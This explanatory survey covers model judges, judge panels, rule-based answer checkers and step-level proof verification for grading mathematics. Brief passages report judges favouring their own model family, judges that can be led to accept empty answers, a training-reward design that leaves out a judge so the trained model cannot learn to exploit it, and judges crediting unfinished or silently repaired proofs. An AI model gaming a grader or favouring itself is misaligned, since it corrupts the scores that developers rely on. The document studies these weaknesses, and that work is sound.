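# Panels of AI judges for grading mathematics and multi-step reasoning

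## Model judges, panels and the question-answering result

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another language model's output. Developers use model judges to rank systems, choose training data and score benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) whose answers vary too much in wording for a simple program to mark. People can also do this work, but they are slow and expensive. A panel is a group of different model judges that grade the same output separately, with a voting rule that combines their grades into one.

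Much of the case for panels goes back to an experiment that Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). A panel of three small models from three different makers agreed with human graders better than did GPT-4, the large OpenAI model that was then the usual judge. The judges graded short factual answers and chat replies. Grading derivations and proofs requires different skills, and how far the result applies to them depends on what exactly the experiment measured.

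### Three ways to set up a judge

The usual classification of set-ups comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In single answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and assigns a score. It relies only on the instructions in its prompt and what it has learned about good answers. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct answer or a worked solution. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Verga and colleagues write these set-ups as J(a), J(a, r) and J(a, b), where J is the judge, a and b are outputs and r is the reference.

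In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scores for single answers can miss small differences in quality, and they shift when the judge model is replaced. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. A common remedy is to run the judge on both orders and count a tie if the verdicts conflict. Reference-guided grading avoids some of these problems, but someone has to supply the reference answer.

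### Measuring agreement with people

A model judge is usually only as credible as its agreement with human graders, and there are several ways to measure that agreement. Suppose a person and a model judge grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 30 answers, but they agree on only 20 of those passes, and they both fail 60.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
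| Human fails | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the human grades are right, the judge has made ten false acceptances (wrong answers that it passed) and ten false rejections (correct answers that it failed). Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Both are 20 out of 30 here. Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, a judge that passed all 100 answers would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.30.

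The raw agreement in the table is 80 out of 100, which sounds good. But most of the answers are wrong, so a judge that failed everything without reading it would agree with the person 70 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both graders kept their pass rates but handed out passes at random. Here both would pass an answer by chance with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would fail it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes pₑ 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The judge that fails everything gets a kappa of exactly zero. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, while noting that opinions differ. Kappa also shifts with the proportion of correct answers in the set, so it is safest to compare judges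 on the same answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversation questions. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A judge with 85% agreement on that benchmark has a kappa of about 0.48. On a benchmark with only two possible verdicts, the average gap was about ten points.

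### The 2024 panel experiment

The panel of Verga and colleagues consisted of Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, all smaller and cheaper than the GPT-4 judge they were compared with. Each judge graded every output independently. When the judges marked outputs as right or wrong, the panel used the majority vote. They graded chat replies from 1 to 5, which often left no clear majority among the three, so the panel used the average.

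Five of the six test sets tested question answering, with HotpotQA counted twice. On Natural Questions (real queries from a search engine), TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) and HotpotQA (questions that draw on several documents), the models under test received ten Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer. On Bamboogle, and on HotpotQA again, they worked as agents that ran several searches and combined the results into an answer, a format known as multi-hop. The sixth set, Arena Hard, contains 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

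Professional annotators at Cohere graded the question-answering outputs. They saw the question, the reference answer (the known correct answer) and one anonymous output, and decided whether the output contained the meaning of the reference. Three people graded each of the 688 outputs from Natural Questions and the 784 from single-hop HotpotQA; one person graded each output from the other sets. The kappas for the three single-hop sets are below, where "exact match" is an answer checker, a program that here searches the output for the text of the reference answer.

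| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets. It beat its own best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, where the gap amounts to about one of the 316 graded outputs. On HotpotQA, Haiku by itself did better than the panel. A single member also beat the panel on both multi-hop sets, with Haiku scoring 0.898 to the panel's 0.896 on Bamboogle and Command R scoring 0.886 to the panel's 0.871 on HotpotQA. The multi-hop results include no GPT-4 judge, so the question-answering comparison with a large model comes only from the three columns above.

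The panel protected against picking the wrong judge. Haiku was the best single member on three of the five sets and Command R on two, and someone who could not know this beforehand would have come close to the best available grade by using all three judges. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a similar gain from voting on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions). In most cases, the majority vote of several model judges agreed with the human majority better than the individual judges did. Larger panels can still fail to beat their best member, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the best of nine judges matched or beat the nine together.

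For chat, Verga and colleagues compared the judges' results with the ranking of models from Chatbot Arena's user votes. The panel's results had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with that ranking, against 0.817 for GPT-4, and a Kendall's tau of 0.778 against 0.667. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Verga and colleagues list scores for nine models, which make 36 pairs. On that count, GPT-4 put six pairs in the wrong order and the panel four. The panel did better, but a difference of two pairs is weak support for a general claim about judges.

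### What kind of task it was

In the question-answering tests, judges compared each output with a reference answer, so they didn't have to work out for themselves whether it was true. The prompt contained the question, the output and the reference answer, along with solved examples and a reminder to accept different date formats, missing middle names and alternative spellings. The judge replied "True" or "False". One solved example, which asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, shows that an output could contradict itself and still pass if it contained the right figure. The output gives 3,767 square kilometres from one source and then 310 from another, the reference answer is 310, and the example is labelled correct.

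People find this sort of grading easy. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), three people graded 1,200 answers to TriviaQA questions and agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average. The researchers concluded that one human grader per answer was enough for the rest of their work.

On Natural Questions, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators less well than the plain text search did. Verga and colleagues describe the task as "essentially a fuzzy string matching exercise" and suspect that GPT-4 reasoned too much, bringing in background knowledge when it only had to compare two pieces of text. They tried several prompts to test this. GPT-4's kappa was 0.518 without solved examples and 0.627 with the standard ones. A prompt that told it not to overthink the task or worry about whether the answer was true in the real world raised kappa to 0.725.

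That change accounts for nearly three quarters of the panel's original lead on Natural Questions. When all the judges used the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 dropped from about 0.73 to 0.509 and the panel fell to 0.699, below GPT-4 and well below Haiku at 0.757. The standard prompt was also a compromise, because the team had picked the version with the best average agreement across judges on a small held-out set. When the panel and GPT-4 each use the better of their two prompts, the panel still leads, 0.763 to 0.725. This lead is much smaller than the original one, and it comes from a task in which extra reasoning made the judging worse. The same advice probably would not help a judge that had to find a gap in a proof.

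### Agreement, favour and cost

Verga and colleagues argue that a mixed panel agrees better with people, shows less favour to models from the same maker as any of its judges, and costs less. These claims need separate tests, because a cheap and even-handed panel could still pass a flawed proof.

The concern that model judges favour their own answers predates the panel. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. They had too little data to say whether this was a real bias. In the 2024 experiment, each judge that was also tested on Bamboogle received its highest accuracy score from itself. On Arena Hard, the GPT-4 judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public ranked it fourth.

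For each judge, Verga and colleagues took the accuracy it assigned to each model on the multi-hop sets and subtracted the accuracy given by human grades. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst judge. This is good evidence that the panel graded models more evenly, but weaker evidence about family favour, because a judge's grades can also be uneven if it marks down long answers or an unfamiliar format.

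Two years later, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured judges' preference for their own family more strictly in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 pairwise judgements of one another's models. To rule out the possibility that judges prefer their own family's answers simply because those answers are better, the researchers compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge with the support the same answers received from the other three. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and this was associated with much of the effect. Changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that gave the four families equal weight. Mixing judges from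 different makers therefore reduces the favouritism, by an amount that depends on which makers are included and whose answers are being graded.

At early 2024 prices, the panel of three small judges was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the mix of input and output. Running all three judges cost $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.25 per million of output, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The team did not time the judges but expected three small models running in parallel to finish before one large one. Prices have since changed, but the cost argument still holds wherever small models can do the grading, as they clearly could when the task was to find a short reference answer in a longer reply.

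It is less clear whether model judges can follow a derivation. Zheng and colleagues had already found GPT-4 misgrading answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve correctly when asked separately. Verga and colleagues cited this work in their conclusion. They wrote that they had tested only three kinds of task and a handful of judges, and had not worked out how to choose the members of a panel. They left open for further work whether the method applied to "math or reasoning evaluations, where language models often struggle".

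## Checking final answers when matching fails

Many mathematics problems have one known final answer. Grading them is the mathematical task closest to the question-answering tests of 2024, because the grader only has to compare an answer with the reference. An answer checker, which is a program that needs very little computation, can do much of this work without a language model and gives the same verdict on every run. Benchmarks use answer checkers to compute scores. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model attempts many problems and the checker's verdict on each attempt is the reward. Because the checker compares only final answers, it passes right answers reached by bad reasoning.

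Most measurements of checkers come from research on that training method. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies and concluded that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while model judges err more often by accepting wrong ones. These studies measured rather different things, so comparing their figures requires some care.

### From a written answer to a verdict

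An answer checker extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference. Extraction usually means finding the box that the model was instructed to put around its answer, and this step can fail even when the answer is correct. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part problem on which a model boxed correct answers to both parts in all eight attempts but scored zero, because the checker read only the last box.

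Normalisation removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces and alternative layout commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write mathematics. The program then compares the two answers in one or more ways:

- As text, 1/2 and 0.5 are different strings, so the answer fails.
- As numbers they are equal. Numerical comparison needs a tolerance, since a fraction like 1/3 has no exact finite decimal.
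- As symbolic expressions, a computer algebra program subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, the answer passes.

Symbolic comparison handles the most cases, but it only works if the program can parse both answers into objects it can subtract. The inequality 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the interval [0, 2] describe the same numbers, but the program can't subtract one from the other, so someone has to write a separate rule to convert between the two notations.

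A checker that compares lists item by item can reject a correct solution set because of its order. If an equation has the roots 1 and 3 and the model writes "3, 1", the checker compares 3 with 1 and rejects the answer. Sorting both lists first would fix this, but the same checker would then accept the point (3, 1) where the correct point is (1, 3). The comparison method therefore has to depend on the kind of answer the question requires.

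Checking a final answer sometimes requires the question itself. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigonometry problem with the reference answer π/4. A model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but the checker marked it wrong.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, to find out which forms of answer checkers wrongly reject. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be an error, so no human grader has to confirm it. Xin tested four configurations of widely used checkers and scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

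| Checker | Gave a verdict | Accepted the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-stage checker (text, number, symbols) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 100% | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A benchmark score can therefore depend on a setting that few papers report.

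Few of the failures came from the mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of those in Math-Verify's default setting, which accepts ½ as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. Harder cases also caused errors. The text normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, and Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets. The three-stage checker accepted every rewrite it could parse, but it could not parse any of the 634 rewritten sets.

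That checker was also the only one of the four to accept wrong answers when Xin changed whole-number answers by one. It tolerates differences of one part in 10,000, so it treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one of 10,000 or more. This is a serious defect for counting problems, whose answers are often large whole numbers.

The acceptance rates in the table are not error rates on real work, because models add stray full stops less often than this test did. To measure errors on real work, Huang and colleagues ran three rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset, and average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the checker. The weakest checker's recall was 0.78 on the hardest dataset. On general-science questions, where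 answers take more varied forms, recall was between 0.35 and 0.58.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models than on answers from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. If they are right, a checker that was good enough for older models will undercount correct answers from newer, stronger ones.

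In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This error rate is much higher than those implied by the recall figures, but it is consistent with them because it is a share of rejected answers rather than of correct ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right and the checker has a recall of 0.90, the checker rejects 80 correct answers. If it also rejects all 200 wrong ones, 29% of its rejections are mistakes. The most common causes of mistaken rejections in the study were words in the answer (including answers in another language), formatting, and differences in notation, such as intervals versus inequalities.

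### What model judges get wrong instead

A model judge can recognise that 45° is π/4 without a special rule, but it may also accept wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge made more errors of both kinds, with 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances, compared with 10.4% and 0% for the checker.

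Suppose the checker and the judge each grade 1,000 answers, half of them correct. The checker accepts 448 of the 500 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 419 of the correct answers and 168 of the 500 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.71. Balanced accuracy is 0.95 for the checker and 0.75 for the judge.

Other judges appeared much better. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, graded all the answers by itself with a precision of at least 0.979 on each of the four datasets. Part of the difference may come from the mix of answers. If 900 of the 1,000 answers in the example were correct, the judge with 33.6% false acceptances would have a precision of 0.96, because there would be few wrong answers to accept. Precision measured on a strong model's work is therefore weak evidence of how a judge treats errors.

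Not all graders lean towards acceptance. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of correct ones. They also report that some judges can be led to accept empty answers, which makes those judges a risky source of rewards in training.

A checker with high precision can still be wrong when it disagrees with a judge. Wang and colleagues graded the same 997 responses with their symbolic checker and with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected one that the checker accepted. Nearly all the disagreements concerned problems whose answers can be written in many forms. On problems from the AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the two disagreed on 2 of 299 responses.

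One of the researchers then examined 40 of the 127 disputed responses without seeing either verdict, and could decide 34 of them. The checker's reason for rejecting a response predicted which verdict was wrong.

| Why the checker rejected | Disputed responses | Decided by hand | Checker or reference wrong | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not parse an answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Found no boxed answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
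| Found the answers unequal | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In all eight judge errors in the second row, the response stopped in the middle of its reasoning and the judge gave credit for the work so far. When the sample is weighted to represent all 127 disputes, the checker or a defective reference answer was at fault in about 68% of them, and the judge in about 32%. The sample is small, especially in the last row, but it suggests a simple remedy, which is to have a program fail responses that contain no final answer and send those with an answer it can't parse to a judge.

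Researchers draw different conclusions from such evidence. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose replacing symbolic comparison with a model judge. They present failures of the symbolic checkers in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and report clear improvements with their judge. Wang and colleagues kept their symbolic checker even after finding that it caused most of the disputes. They were comparing how well models do with different amounts of help, and a judge that credits unfinished work would have inflated the score of any condition that produced long partial solutions. Their checker also gives the same verdict on every run, and anyone can inspect its rules.

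### Rules first, then a judge

A rule-based checker and a model judge can be combined in a cascade. The checker grades every answer, and its acceptances are final. The judge reviews only the answers that the checker rejects, and confirms or overturns each rejection. Because the judge can't undo a correct acceptance, recall can't fall. The only added risk is more false acceptances, which occur when the judge overturns a correct rejection.

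Huang and colleagues measured both effects by pairing the Math-Verify checker with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Averaged over the four mathematics datasets, adding the model raised recall from 0.93 to 0.96 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.987. Among the answers Math-Verify had rejected, the model recovered only 59% of the correct ones, and about a fifth of those it accepted were wrong. The cascade still did well overall because Math-Verify had already settled most of the answers.

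The rules also keep small judges from making mistakes on easy cases. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model had a recall of 0.78 on one dataset when it graded every answer by itself, and 0.976 in a cascade. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models overthink simple comparisons, as GPT-4 seemed to do in the question-answering experiment. A cascade also saves money because the judge grades fewer answers. Xu and colleagues built a small judge for the second stage of a cascade.

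The gain can be far larger when answers are varied. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for physics problems, some from international olympiads. The first stage is a rule-based checker with a separate method for each of nine types of answer, including numbers, equations, intervals, ordered lists and short phrases. The second stage is a DeepSeek model that reads the problem, the reference answer and solution, and the candidate's full solution. Its prompt tells it to decide only whether the final answers are equivalent, not to grade the derivation.

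Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, attempted each of the 280 olympiad questions 24 times, producing 6,720 answers. The rules accepted 739 of them. The judge then accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981 and rejected the other 4,228, which raised the share of accepted answers from 11% to 37%. The recovered answers included rearranged equations, different names for the same constant, and intervals in place of inequalities.

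If every verdict of the judge was right, there were 739 + 1,753 = 2,492 correct answers, and the rules found

739 / 2,492 = 29.65%

of them. That is the recall of the rules, but it depends on the assumption about the judge. If a third of the judge's 1,753 acceptances were wrong, the recall of the rules would be about 39%, which is still very low. The precision of the rules comes out as exactly 1 only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the judge would have agreed with every answer the rules accepted. When they use the checker to reward a model in training, they leave the judge out, so that the model can't learn to exploit it.

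### Whether a panel helps

A panel is well suited to the second stage of a cascade, which receives the answers that are hardest to match. Snopov and Magai (2026) used one there in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*. They tested 15 systems, each with and without mathematical software, on 133 problems drawn from research papers. A symbolic checker accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. Three models from different makers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then graded the rest separately and decided by majority vote. The panel overturned 747 rejections, mostly of correct answers in a different form.

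The three judges were unanimous in 97.2% of their verdicts. They split on about 68 answers, with one judge outvoted each time, so an average member of the panel disagreed with the majority about 23 times, or on 0.6% of all the answers in the study. Replacing the panel with one of its members would therefore hardly have changed the scores. However, agreement does not prove that the judges were right, and all three were also among the systems whose answers they graded.

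Xu and colleagues effectively used a unanimity rule with two judges, counting an answer that failed matching as correct only if both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini accepted it. They checked 200 of these accepted answers by hand and found that 199 were correct. That is high precision, but the check did not cover correct answers that either judge had rejected, and it does not show how well either judge would have done alone.

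Gupta and Joshi report that in the work on CompassVerifier, a model trained to check answers, most answers on which verifiers disagreed were wrong. If that holds for a given panel, a split vote is a reason to reject the answer. A majority rule would pass an answer with two votes out of three, while a unanimity rule would fail it and usually be right.

None of these studies directly tests the panel method. A direct test would require human grades on a set of disputed answers, separate verdicts from each judge, and a comparison of the combined verdicts with those of the best single judge. No published experiment appears to have done this for judging whether mathematical answers are equivalent.

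A panel may improve only slightly on a single judge. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o alone to label the answers in their study, and compared its labels with those of two people on 1,000 answers. The average kappa was 0.93, higher than any judge or panel reached in the question-answering experiment, though kappas from different sets are not strictly comparable. A panel has more room to help on hard cases, where Gupta and Joshi cite a loss of about 20 points of accuracy for general models.

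More votes are also unlikely to help when the reference answer is wrong, because every judge on the panel receives the same one. Of the 34 disputes that Wang and colleagues settled by hand, 6 involved a defective reference. Elsewhere in their data, the reference answer to a problem about the largest palindrome of a certain kind was 4,884, but the correct answer was 49,894. A panel of judges that faithfully compare answers with that reference will mark the correct answer wrong.

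## Why a multi-step solution is harder to judge than an answer

To grade a final answer against a reference, a judge only has to compare two short pieces of mathematics. To grade a derivation or a proof, it has to check that each step follows from earlier ones, that the argument covers every case, that every cited theorem applies, and that the whole proves the statement in the problem rather than a weaker one. A single bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it.

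On hard problems, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to look for errors in solutions written by language models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a flawed step. The share rose to 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, both olympiad-level sets.

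### A right answer that proves nothing

Suppose the problem is to find the minimum of 1/x + 4/y for positive x and y with x + y = 1. A solution tries three values of x.

| x | y | 1/x + 4/y |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 9.33 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 |

The solution then gives the minimum as 9. This is the right answer, so an answer checker passes it. The arithmetic is also right, so a judge that only recalculates each line finds nothing wrong. The judge has to notice that the solution never rules out a smaller result at one of the infinitely many other possible values of x.

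The same method fails on an almost identical problem. If the expression is 1/x + 2/y, the three trials give 6.67, 6 and 6, so the solution would give 6 as the minimum. The true minimum is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, at x ≈ 0.41.

A proof has to show that the original expression never falls below 9. Substituting y = 1 − x and subtracting 9 gives

1/x + 4/(1 − x) − 9 = (3x − 1)² / (x(1 − x))

The square is never negative, and the denominator is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1, so the expression is at least 9. It equals 9 when x = 1/3. The proof needs both the lower bound and a point that reaches it.

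A different attempt leaves out the second part. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so 1/x + 4/y is at least 4/√(xy). Since xy is at most 1/4, the expression is at least 8. Both inequalities are true, but the first is an equality only when y = 4x and the second only when x = y. These conditions can't both hold for positive x and y, so the expression never reaches 8. A judge without a reference answer could find every inequality valid and pass a solution that gives 8 as the minimum.

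Other solutions are harder to classify. A student might set the derivative to zero, find x = 1/3 and give 9 as the answer without showing that this point is a minimum. The missing argument takes one line. Some graders would accept the omission and others would take off a point, so the judge also needs a standard for how much justification to require.

Models often generalise from a few cases. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested models on 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems and used a separate model judge to look for each of four kinds of flaw. On average, 59.7% of solutions generalised from particular cases, and 85.0% had a logical gap. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions had the right answer and passed all four checks. The judges for these two flaws matched human labels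 on 91% and 96% of a development set, respectively. A single judge that looked for every kind of flaw agreed poorly with people.

### Two tests of step-by-step judging

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions from twelve models. The judge reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and returns the number of the first flawed step, or −1 if it finds none. Flaws include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. The test stops at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution gives x as 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still produce wrong results.

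A judge's score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the faulty step and the share of correct solutions it accepts. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad problems. Three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote the 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. Mathematicians with access to the official solutions marked each step, which took more than 500 hours. A step failed if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without enough support. By this standard, 780 steps failed, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a judge can't do well by remembering an answer.

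Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 when it had to find the first error in Hard2Verify. The table below gives results for marking every step. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps marked correct and the share of flawed steps marked flawed, while balanced accuracy is their ordinary average. The last columns give the two shares, which can be calculated from these two averages.

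| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Correct steps passed | Flawed steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 24.7 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 98% | 10% |

Newer models have not clearly done better. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored a balanced F1 of 85.3 with the original Hard2Verify prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With the paper's own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the flawed steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have scored below its predecessor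 because the new prompt tells judges to leave out vague criticisms, and any step they don't mention counts as passed.

A judge can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. GPT-5's balanced F1 was 89.5 when Pandit and colleagues counted only whether it correctly passed or failed the whole solution, but 69.7 when it had to identify the first flawed step. The score rose to 75.7 when they had it mark every step and took the first one it failed. GPT-5 therefore probably rejected some flawed solutions by objecting to the wrong step, which matters if a person or another model will use its comments to fix the proof.

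Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance and one of the weaker judges in the study, accepted two flawed solutions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, much like the solution that tried three values of x. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases but left one out, and cited a theorem without explaining how it gave the required estimate.

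### Passing sound work is the easy part

The judges in the table differ far more in catching flaws than in passing correct steps. They passed 88% to 98% of correct steps, with the two weakest judges passing the most, and caught 10% to 79% of flawed steps. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, saw the same pattern when judges graded whole proofs. On all three of their datasets, strong and weak models passed sound proofs at almost the same rate but rejected flawed ones at widely different rates.

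A judge can correctly pass a sound proof without understanding it, simply by finding nothing wrong, so a high pass rate on sound proofs is poor evidence of skill. To reject a flawed proof for a good reason, the judge has to find where the argument fails.

As with final answers, precision falls when many of the solutions are flawed. Huang and colleagues' scores for GPT-5-mini as a judge of 1,000 olympiad proofs imply that it passed about 92% of the sound proofs and rejected about 66% of the flawed ones. If 300 of 1,000 proofs are sound, a judge with these rates passes about 275 sound proofs and 240 flawed ones, so nearly half of the proofs it passes are flawed.

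### How single judges compare on whole proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open-weight models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. The proofs came from three sets of olympiad problems with human grades. On the two sets with a seven-point scale, only full marks counted as correct. The judges saw only the problem and the candidate proof. Each judge graded every proof three times with each of three prompts.

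Average balanced accuracy ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a modest gap for models that differ so much in size, although a judge that guesses at random would already score 50%. Nearly all of the gap came from missed flaws. The smaller models' rate of false acceptance was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while their rate of false rejection was only 1.1 points higher. (Naik and colleagues call a missed flaw a "false negative".)

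The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues counted how often a judge gave the same verdict on a proof all three times. Smaller models were up to 25 points behind the frontier models. Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how much a single run can be trusted. Every model given more time to reason became more consistent, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake all three times.

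The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. One of the three prompts, which required a strict check of each step, lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges' averages. With this prompt, most models caught almost every flaw but also rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working through a proof line by line can miss that a later part resolves an apparent problem.

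### Two ways to miss a flaw

Naik and colleagues found two recurring failures in the explanations that judges gave for false acceptances. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed argument as if it had checked it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, restated an invalid combination of inequalities and declared it correct. In the minimum problem, such a judge might write that the solution establishes the minimum by evaluating the expression at three points and finding that 9 is the smallest value.

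In the second failure, the judge repairs a gap without reporting it. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the missing justification for a proof with an incomplete case analysis, then passed the proof. On the minimum problem, the judge might derive the formula with (3x − 1)², confirm that 9 is right, and give the solution credit for a proof it does not contain. This failure requires some mathematical ability, so a stronger judge is not automatically safe from it. Naik and colleagues found both failures across all the models they examined. A set of more specific prompts got the smaller models to find most of the errors they had missed, so these models evidently had much of the ability they needed but did not always use it.

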